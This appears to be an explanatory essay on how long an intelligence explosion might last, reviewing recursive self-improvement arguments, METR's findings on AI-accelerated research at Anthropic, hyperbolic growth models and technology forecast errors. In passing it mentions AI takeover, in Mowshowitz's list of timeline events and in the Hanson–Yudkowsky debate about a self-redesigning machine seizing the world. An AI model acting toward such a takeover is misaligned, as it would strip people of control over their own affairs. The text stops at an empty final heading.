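# How long an intelligence explosion would take, and why long-run forecasts of technological acceleration are unreliable

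## What an intelligence explosion is and which durations are in question

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the work of improving AI that progress becomes much faster than before. The idea rests on a feedback loop. A company uses an AI system to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. This work produces an improved system, which then does the same work faster or better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun on a small scale, and it could continue for years without becoming an explosion.

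### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could. The new machine would be an even better designer, and the process would repeat. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

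The steps in Good's argument include no durations. He thought it more probable than not that the first such machine would come within the twentieth century, but that is a guess about when the explosion would begin. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. This definition compares speeds, so a development could be explosive in Good's sense for a month or for a century.

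The philosopher David Chalmers ran into the same gap when he set out the argument as premises and a conclusion. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) starts from the first machine more intelligent than any human and supposes that each machine creates a significantly more intelligent successor. By mathematical induction, the series eventually reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The induction doesn't determine how long this takes. A chain of 100 improvements would take a little over three months at one a day, and a century at one a year. Chalmers acknowledges that his conclusion omits the words "soon after". To restore them, he adds the premise that machines beyond the human level will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. He still has to stipulate how long "soon after" is.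 He settles on "within decades", thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, and notes that some people would say days.

Chalmers also identifies the assumption the argument most depends on, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This may be false. In his example, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before it, but the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. So Good's argument leaves open how far the process goes as well as how long it takes.

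### Start, duration, peak speed and extent

Someone who asks how fast AI will improve itself may be asking about any of four things. The start date is when the explosion begins. The duration is the time from a stated beginning to a stated end. The peak speed is the highest rate of progress in between, and the extent is how much better the systems are at the end than at the beginning.

Public statements often fail to distinguish these. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) collected several examples. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that the intelligence explosion would apparently be happening in 2027, which is closest to a start date. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, which is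 a hedged end date. Neither is a duration, and subtracting one date from the other would give a duration only if both people had the same process and definitions in mind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about talk of "timelines" in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which lists six different events that people may be counting down to, including a system with some particular capability, the point at which humans drop out of AI research, and a visible takeover by AI.

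Peak speed and extent have also been estimated, though roughly. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, measures both in effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Forethought estimates that better software alone could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion, or about 40 doublings) before physical limits stop it. Effective compute for training had recently been doubling about every three months, and at that pace 40 doublings would take ten years. Forethought puts the theoretical top speed at about 100 times that, or a doubling every day or so, which would cut the time to about six weeks. For a fixed extent, the duration therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly progress speeds up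 and how close it comes to the top speed.

The peak speed of an intelligence explosion doesn't determine how far it goes or how long it takes to become fast. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves rapidly and then slows after about three orders of magnitude, which is only two and a half years' worth of progress at the recent pace. In its "gradual" scenario, progress is at first no faster than it was in 2020–2024, because the feedback loop depends on new chips and chip factories that take time to build, and it becomes extremely fast only later.

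### How the chosen start and end change the answer

In an invented history, AI tools double the pace of AI research in year 0. In year 3, AI systems take over all of the research, and the pace rises to five times the original. By year 6, AI outperforms people at all work, including manual work. Progress then slows because factories and power stations take time to build, and it stops in year 20 when it reaches physical limits.

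The length of the explosion depends on the start and end points chosen. One possible end point is when AI has made as much progress since the start as it would have made in ten years at the old pace. If the explosion started at year 0, it lasted 3.8 years, because three years at double the old pace gave six years' worth of progress and 0.8 years at five times the old pace gave the other four. If it started at year 3, when the pace was already five times the old one, it lasted two years.

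| Start | End: ten years' progress | End: superhuman at all work | End: physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace of research (year 0) | 3.8 years | 6 years | 20 years |
| AI does all the research (year 3) | 2 years | 3 years | 17 years |

Two forecasters could agree about every event in this history and still report durations that differ by a factor of ten.

The milestones in use raise the same difficulty. The AI Futures Project uses two. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, as Mowshowitz describes it, can automate all white-collar work. A duration measured from the first to the second leaves out the earlier years of partial automation and all manual work.

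By some definitions, an intelligence explosion may already have started. After its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, as Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Human researchers remained in control throughout. The start could therefore be dated to around October 2025 if partial automation counts, but the explosion has not started if full automation is required.

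Even when the threshold is agreed, the date it was crossed can be disputed. Anthropic set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and in August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can hardly settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

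### Patterns of growth

A duration also depends on the shape of the curve between start and end. Growth is exponential when the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate, stays the same. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten.

Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling again takes a year, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first two doublings then take 1.9 years instead of 2, a difference few people would notice, but the first ten take about six and a half years instead of ten. If the pattern never broke, infinitely many doublings would fit into ten years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a finite-time singularity, and in practice the model must fail by then.

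Levelling-off growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as the quantity nears a ceiling. If the ceiling in the same example is 1,000, the quantity reaches 31 after five years, compared with 32 for the pure exponential, and about 970 after fifteen years, compared with nearly 33,000. The three curves look similar early on, but the exponential reaches 1,024 in ten years, the faster-than-exponential curve reaches it in six and a half, and the S-curve never does.

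An intelligence explosion does not require faster-than-exponential growth. If a capability that used to double every year began to double every month and continued at that rate, progress would be much faster than before, which is enough to meet the definition. A short doubling time also does not imply a short generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, because a single slow round may bring several doublings.

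The choice of quantity also matters. Chalmers points out that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. In the finding about Anthropic, "twice as fast" means that a line on a chart of test scores became about twice as steep. If each extra point on the index corresponds to multiplying effective compute by a fixed factor, then the doubling time of effective compute roughly halved. Otherwise, the chart doesn't give a doubling time.

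### Research time and calendar time

Calendar time is ordinary elapsed time. Research time measures work, and one research year is the amount a given team of human researchers would do in a calendar year. Several early arguments for a very short explosion depend on converting research time into calendar time. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later marked the essay obsolete. In this version, computing speed doubles every two years of research work. Once AI systems do that work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, but the researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three. The infinite series adds up to four years. Each doubling still takes two research years, and the calendar time shrinks only because the AI researchers work faster.

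The conversion works only for the parts of research that speed up. Suppose a new model takes nine months of thinking and coding and three months of training, which is Forethought's rough figure for training a leading system. AI researchers who work ten times as fast cut the nine months to 0.9, but the training run still takes three. The project shrinks from 12 months to 3.9, so it goes about three times as fast rather than ten.

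METR found that Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports, while benchmark scores rose only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and the larger one comes from informal polls and interviews. Anyone who treated the 12 as the speed of progress would estimate a duration several times too short.

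### What an estimate would need

A useful estimate of the duration need not be a single number, but it should at least be narrow enough to tell months from decades. A forecaster could arrive at one if

1. past technological progress supplies a rate that applies to the explosion, or
2. measurable quantities describe the feedback loop well enough to calculate its rate;

and if, whichever of these holds,

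3. the rate or the quantities stay stable while the process runs, or change in a known way, and
4. no unforeseen discovery or obstacle dominates the outcome.

Someone who denies that history supplies a rate for an intelligence explosion thinks it has no usable reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. Chalmers objected in 2010 to forecasts that extrapolated the speed of computer hardware, because the hardware trend, though real, did not measure progress in software, which he considered the bottleneck. The writer Ramez Naam raises a similar doubt about benchmark trends in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data published by OpenAI and Google that the length of real research tasks AI can complete is growing much more slowly than those trends predict. If he is right, extending the benchmark curve gives the wrong rate, even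 if the benchmark was carefully built. A forecaster without a historical rate could still try to model the feedback loop.

If no one can measure the feedback loop, the equations might be correct and still yield no duration, because there would be no numbers to put into them. An explosion follows if a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to another 10 per cent gain, and a fizzle follows if it leads to only 5, but Good's reasoning doesn't establish which would happen. Any estimate would then have to rest on history alone. If history is also an unreliable guide, there is no basis for any figure, long or short, although an explosion might still happen.

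The rate may also be unstable, so even an accurate measurement at the start may soon be out of date. Mowshowitz warns that when a forecaster extrapolates an exponential, small changes in how fast things accelerate can make a dramatic difference to when they happen. In the example above, ten doublings take six and a half years if each is 10 per cent shorter than the last, and almost sixteen if each is 10 per cent longer. After two doublings, the two cases are only about ten weeks apart.

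Good wrote in 1965 that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" An unforeseen principle could greatly shorten the process, or an unforeseen obstacle could lengthen it. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay suggests that some scientific problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway on them. Chalmers deals with one class of obstacles by adding the words "absent defeaters" to his premises, where defeaters include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A forecaster may do the same with a duration, estimating how long the process would take if nothing intervened. Such an estimate can be quite precise and still leave the length of the actual event unknown.

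## The long history of growth as a guide to the next acceleration

The growth of the human population and its output is the longest record a forecaster could use to estimate a growth rate. World output took about a thousand years to double after the year 0, while the doubling that ended in 2019 took only 19 years. Some forecasters fit a smooth curve to this acceleration and extend it. Others look at the large jumps in growth, such as the one that came with the spread of farming, and assume the next one will resemble them.

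### Von Foerster's doomsday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed instead that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster.

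This assumption leads to a hyperbola, in which population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until a fixed date. The best fit put the date in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. In 1960, with 67 years left, the formula gives about 2.7 billion people, a little under the true figure. Each doubling then takes half of the remaining time, so the population doubles in about 33 years, then 17, then 8, and becomes infinite on the fixed date. The three named the day as Friday 13 November 2026, which Roodman (2020) remarks in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* was evidently a joke.

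The curve fitted two thousand years of population estimates with a typical error of about 7 per cent. Its inventors also calculated that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. For decades the forecast seemed to hold. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994.

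By then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The curve required it to keep rising, to about 13 per cent by 2019. *End of the world in 2026?* uses later data to show that total population left the curve only around 2000, so anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the failure some thirty years late. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted that world population was still finite a month before the predicted date.

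*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to the formula's lack of any limit on resources. That explanation fits poorly with how growth slowed, because in most of the world women had fewer children while living standards rose. In von Foerster's loop, more people led to better technology, which led to more people. The second link broke when families stopped having more children as their incomes rose. The margin of five and a half years did not account for this possibility, since it measured only how precisely the data fixed the date if growth kept following the curve.

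### From population to output

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation in 1993 and extended it back a million years. A larger population has more ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once, so technology improves faster for everybody. For most of history, better technology then fed more people. In *WEEK 2*, notes for an economic history course, DeLong (2026) describes the same pattern from 5000 BC to 1500, when technology improved and the population grew but most people's lives got no better. Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which again produces a hyperbola. His model also allows for the modern slowdown.

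Roodman applied the idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considered output a better indicator of the capacity to innovate than population is. He illustrates the source of the acceleration with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, which takes each input from 2 to 6. This tripling of every input raises output ninefold, to 36.

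Roodman then added chance to the model, so that a plague or a lucky invention affects all later growth. He fitted the model to estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of the first twenty runs, output exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it still had not exploded by AD 5000. For histories that start from the actual output of 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side. Under the fitted model, the probability that output never explodes is almost zero.

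Like von Foerster's margin, the 16 years are valid only if the model has the right form. Roodman tested this by fitting the model to the data before each date and comparing its forecast with the actual outcome. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, and all four readings since 1990 were low compared with the forecasts. A rough calculation that ignores chance shows how much the recent misfit matters. In a hyperbolic model, the time left is 1 divided by the product of the current growth rate and an exponent. The exponent measures how strongly growth responds to size, and Roodman puts it at about 0.55. An explosion in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Actual growth was about 3.7 per cent, which moves the date to nearly 2070.

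Growth also accelerates all the way along a hyperbola, so the curve has an end date but no point that marks the start of an explosion. To estimate how long the explosion would take, a forecaster has to choose the growth rate at which it starts. With Roodman's exponent, about 18 years remain before the end date once the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year, and about six once it grows by 30 per cent.

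Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. He reads the singularity as a sign that something the model leaves out, such as the time people need to adopt inventions, must eventually matter. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that human history is unstable and that the range of possible futures is wide. This is much more cautious than predicting a singularity in 2047, plus or minus 16 years.

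The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known claim about accelerating progress, which he called the law of accelerating returns. In a 2001 essay he argued that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. Steady doubling gives about 15,000 years, and no one has a unit for measuring either amount of progress. He later used projections of computing power to date the singularity to 2045. His evidence for the longer trend was a chart of milestones, from the first life to the computer, in which the gaps between milestones keep shrinking. That pattern depends heavily on who chooses the milestones. People remember the recent past in more detail, so a similar list from 1900 would probably have shown the gaps shrinking towards 1900.

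### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson describes two million years of world output as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last. On his data, the best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. His exponential models had errors below 2 per cent, though they have more adjustable parameters.

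He tried two versions. One adds four exponentials together. The other combines three in a formula that lets each transition be sudden or gradual.

| | Three modes | Four terms |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Doubling time, intermediate term | none | 58 years |
| Doubling time, industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
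| Average error | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Inferred doubling time of the next mode | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 0.05 to 4 years |

To estimate the next doubling time, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would be about as large as an earlier one. For the earliest comparison he used the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size had doubled about every 34 million years. In the three-mode version, each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The four-term version, which fits the past almost equally well, splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller steps. If the next step is only as large as the most recent one, the new doubling time is four years.

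Hanson preferred three modes, partly because the 58-year term had no obvious meaning. But the three-mode version requires industry to have a natural doubling time of 6.3 years, and the world economy had never grown that fast. Hanson's explanation was that the transition from farming was still under way and would reach its midpoint around 2020. The economy then took 19 years to double in the period ending in 2019, which shows no sign of such a speed-up. If the 6.3 years is replaced with the 15 years he observed, the predicted doubling time for the next mode lengthens to between three and five weeks.

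Hanson's estimate also changed considerably as he worked on it. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an email from June 1998, he gave one month to four years for the next doubling time and expected the change within about 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, an essay from the same month, he used a model of investment and put the fast mode about a century and a half away. In the December 2000 version of his growth-modes paper, he wrote of a doubling time "measured in days, not years" and said the evidence suggested this only "weakly".

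Hanson's start dates for the next transition are no more reliable. If the industrial era brings as many doublings of output as an earlier era did, the three-mode version of his model puts it in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier era is used. When he refitted the model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry barely changed, but the midpoint of the transition moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing were less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

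In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson points out that the transition to farming took a few millennia and the transition to industry a few centuries, each much less time than the old economy had needed to double. The economy now doubles every 15 years, so the next transition should take well under 15 years. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable change, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. Hanson expects growth to speed up by between 60 and 250 times, with a final doubling time of a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

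### Economies or brains

In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether past economic transitions are the right reference class for an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought they were. He argued that most gains are small and come from people who build and use things, so large systems improve smoothly, and economies most smoothly of all. In his account, a jump requires an innovation that affects nearly everything at once. Machines that could replace human labour would qualify, even if they were no cleverer than people, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. He doubted that a single machine might redesign itself repeatedly within a week and then take over the world.

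Yudkowsky objected that farming and industry gave better tools and institutions to human brains that stayed much the same, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the minds themselves. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better precedent. The brain roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and human power over the world grew by a far larger factor. Natural selection produced this change without getting any better at designing brains, while an AI that designs AI would also improve as a designer. Yudkowsky expected a jump to far greater intelligence to take weeks or hours.

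Hanson replied that forecasters should prefer concepts that people have already tested on many cases, as economists have tested theories of growth. Yudkowsky's precedent also doesn't provide a timescale for AI. Suppose the human brain tripled in size over 2.5 million years, or 100,000 generations of 25 years each. An AI that went through one design generation a day would take 274 years to complete 100,000 generations, while one that went through a generation a minute would take ten weeks. An engineer should get more out of each generation than blind selection does, but we can't infer from the precedent how much more.

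Past economic accelerations suggest a transition of perhaps five years and certainly less than 15, while the evolution of the brain is compatible with hours or centuries. Yudkowsky's short figure comes from his view of how AI would work, and he would have to defend it on those grounds. He may still be right that the economic cases are the wrong comparison, in which case Hanson's five-year estimate, though fairly precise, would not apply to an intelligence explosion.

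### Few cases and guessed data

Even if economic transitions are the right reference class, there have been very few of them. Hanson's estimate of one to two weeks for the next doubling time depends on three ratios, one of which involves animal brains. If the next speed-up is another independent draw from the same distribution, as he assumes, the chance that it falls between the lowest and highest of the first three is one half. The next doubling time is therefore as likely as not to fall outside his range. If only the two transitions in human history count, the chance that a third would fall between them is one in three.

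The data are also poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He found the evidence at least as consistent with a simpler story than the hyperbola, in which growth rates rose once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. When he used the standard population figures up to 1700 to estimate how strongly growth responds to population size, his interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, the value for ordinary exponential growth. He also suspects that Kremer's model exaggerates the role of new ideas before modern times, when much growth came from clearing land and from the spread of crops and animals.

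An example from the researcher Paul Christiano, in his exchange with Garfinkel, shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on a guess about population in the year 0. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated at some point. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low, and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite believable. Christiano accepted that the evidence for acceleration before 1500 would then disappear.

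Christiano still thought the smooth curve more plausible. In his post *Hyperbolic growth*, the doublings of world output that ended between 1570 and 1975 took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. Three fixed exponentials fit this better-documented period badly, despite having more parameters. Garfinkel answered that a single drawn-out transition could look much the same, and that the figures for 1500 to 1800 are largely guesses. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised populations in those centuries, which may have been a one-off. Christiano's list continues with a doubling of 20 years and then one of more than 20, so the acceleration stopped in the period with the best data.

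Roodman defended the smooth curve on different grounds. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size, which corresponds to an exponent of one. But any exponent above zero eventually produces a singularity, and Roodman's estimate of the exponent was only about half as large as Kremer's. Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes, but he doubted that this was reassuring, because in Hanson's scheme an economy that doubles in weeks could start doubling in seconds within days.

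These replies do show that faster growth is possible. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, also argues that it is possible, because growth has sped up greatly before, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase. Christiano's verdict on whether an acceleration is coming soon was "maybe, maybe not". A forecaster can hold that view without having any idea whether the acceleration would take one year or thirty.

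### Whether the mechanism carries over to AI

The best reason to connect this history with AI is Kremer's mechanism, in which more people have more ideas. AI systems could do the work of the extra people. A company that earns money from them can buy more chips and run more copies, so economic growth could again increase the number of minds, as it did before human families became smaller. But growth also depends on other things. Garfinkel points out that growth rates today differ enormously between countries, that population explains little of the difference, and that bad political institutions can hold an economy back for a long time. A million copies of one AI system may also have fewer distinct ideas than a million people with different lives.

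Even if the mechanism carries over to AI, it won't run at its old speed. For most of history the loop ran through births, and children took many years to become workers. Hanson expects faster growth partly because machine workers can be made much faster than human workers can be raised and educated. This difference makes AI a candidate for the next acceleration, but it also makes the old growth rates useless for timing it. Hanson avoids this problem by using the ratios between rates, but nothing in the mechanism explains why growth should speed up by a factor of about 150 again. To estimate a duration from the mechanism, a forecaster would need to know how quickly AI research turns effort into better AI, which can't be found in records of past populations or economies.

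## How fast particular technologies have improved and how forecast errors grow

Data on single technologies are much better than data on whole economies. Yearly costs for dozens of products, from transistors to beer, go back ten years or more, so researchers can test a forecasting method on them thousands of times, whereas whole economies provide only two or three past transitions to study. Many technologies improve at a fairly steady rate, and the errors in forecasting them are fairly predictable in size. But this holds only while the rate stays steady, and an intelligence explosion would change the rate.

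### Moore's law and experience curves

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now apply "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by about the same percentage every year. The cost after t years is p₀e^(μt), where p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the drift. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10 per cent a year.

An older rule links progress to production rather than time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft, proposed that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. The usual explanation for this relationship, called an experience curve, is that manufacturers learn by doing.

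In normal times the two rules give much the same forecast. Suppose that each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, and that total production doubles every three years. Both rules then predict that the cost will fall by about 7 per cent a year. If production suddenly began to double every year, Wright's law would predict a fall of 20 per cent a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7 per cent. An intelligence explosion would be more like the second case, since research would grow much faster than before, so a forecast of it would depend on which rule is right.

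The best available data can't settle whether Wright's law or Moore's law is the better rule. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules on 62 technologies with between 10 and 39 years of data each. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the two rules coincide when production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that when one rule missed, the other nearly always missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

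A rule that combined time and production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Forecasts also got less accurate further into the future. Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030.

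### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast forecast errors should grow. They collected cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. They based each forecast on only the five yearly cost changes before it and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

Their simplest model is a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by the drift plus a random shock, and K is the typical size of a shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost continues from its new, worse level.

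A forecast made with this model has two sources of error. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past yearly changes. Because each change includes a shock, the average is off by about K/√m. This mistake recurs every year, so after τ years it amounts to τK/√m. The new shocks that arrive after the forecast add up to about K√τ. The two errors are independent, so their squares add:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

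With eight past changes and a horizon of 20 years, the bracket is 20 + 400/8 = 70. The typical error is K times the square root of 70, or about 8.4K, compared with about 1.1K one year ahead. Most of the 20-year error comes from the second term, because a small error in the estimated drift builds up over 20 years.

The error is in logarithms, which are hard to interpret, so the table converts it for four technologies. It uses the drift and noise that Farmer and Lafond measured for each and assumes eight past changes. The last column divides the error by the drift to show roughly how many years early or late the technology would reach a given cost.

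| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | K | Typical error in cost after 20 years | Typical error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | factor of 1.2 | 8 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | factor of 3.5 | 13 years |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | factor of 7.5 | 4 years |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | factor of 1,000 | 8 years |

Forecasts for transistors have a larger error in cost than those for solar modules but a much smaller error in timing, because transistor costs fall so fast that a 7.5-fold drop takes only four years. However, speed alone doesn't make timing easier to predict, because the faster improvers among the 53 technologies also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved the fastest, yet its timing error is the same as milk's.

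The 8.4K figure is also somewhat too low, because it assumes that the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from the same eight changes raises the figure to about 9.9K. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, which makes errors accumulate faster. Even when K is known, the amount of clustering that best matched the real forecasts raises the 8.4K to about 11K. With that adjustment, the errors grew with distance almost exactly as the model predicted.

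This is an impressive result for such a simple model, and it gives forecasters of ordinary technologies a realistic margin of error. The selection of technologies makes the model look a little better than it is, because a forecaster in 1970 could not have known which products would still be improving decades later. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Beyond 11 years, even the technologies they kept tended to improve slightly more slowly than forecast.

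### When the drift changes

The formula allows for uncertainty about the drift but assumes that the drift never changes. Suppose someone forecasts transistor costs 20 years ahead, and the rate of improvement doubles after ten years. By the end, the forecast of the logarithm of cost is off by about 5, two and a half times the typical error of 2. If progress instead becomes ten times as fast, the error is about 45, more than 20 times the typical one. Under the model, an error that large would practically never happen. A longer record wouldn't help, because it would only make the forecaster more certain of the old rate.

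Farmer and Lafond acknowledge several clear breaks in the trends they study, but argue that such breaks are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting hopeless. That conclusion is reasonable for chemicals and solar panels. It is less reassuring for someone forecasting an intelligence explosion, who assumes a very large break from the start and has to predict what happens after it.

Past breaks might at least show how large such changes tend to be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends. It measured each jump by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. If a record had been rising by two units a year and suddenly rose 200 units above its trend, the jump would be 100 years.

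Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. In all, 63 events produced 88 jumps. Many of these jumps occurred in patchy data where the earlier trend was unclear, and only ten events caused a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke from the earlier trend. The first nuclear weapons were one of the ten, and were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive.

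AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the proportions of its trends with jumps are probably too high for technology in general. Even in this sample, a trend had a large, clear jump only about once in a thousand years, or roughly a 2 per cent chance during a 20-year forecast. Neither of the two AI trends in the sample, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition from 2010 to 2012, had a jump of more than ten years' progress.

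Lasting changes in the rate of progress affect how long an intelligence explosion would take more than single jumps do, and they seem to have been fairly common. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow.

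These changes vary widely in size. When printing arrived, the doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, so growth became about 2.4 times as fast. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, went from rising 0.41 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year, which is 14 times as fast. Land speed records went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164, about 90 times as fast. Even a forecaster who knew that AI progress was about to speed up sharply would have no typical factor for estimating by how much.

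One of the trends, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships, also resembled the runaway population curve of the 1960s. It had followed a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola, so the size of the jump depends heavily on the curve one assumes. The ship lost money, and Grace's impression is that about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

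### The growing effort behind steady trends

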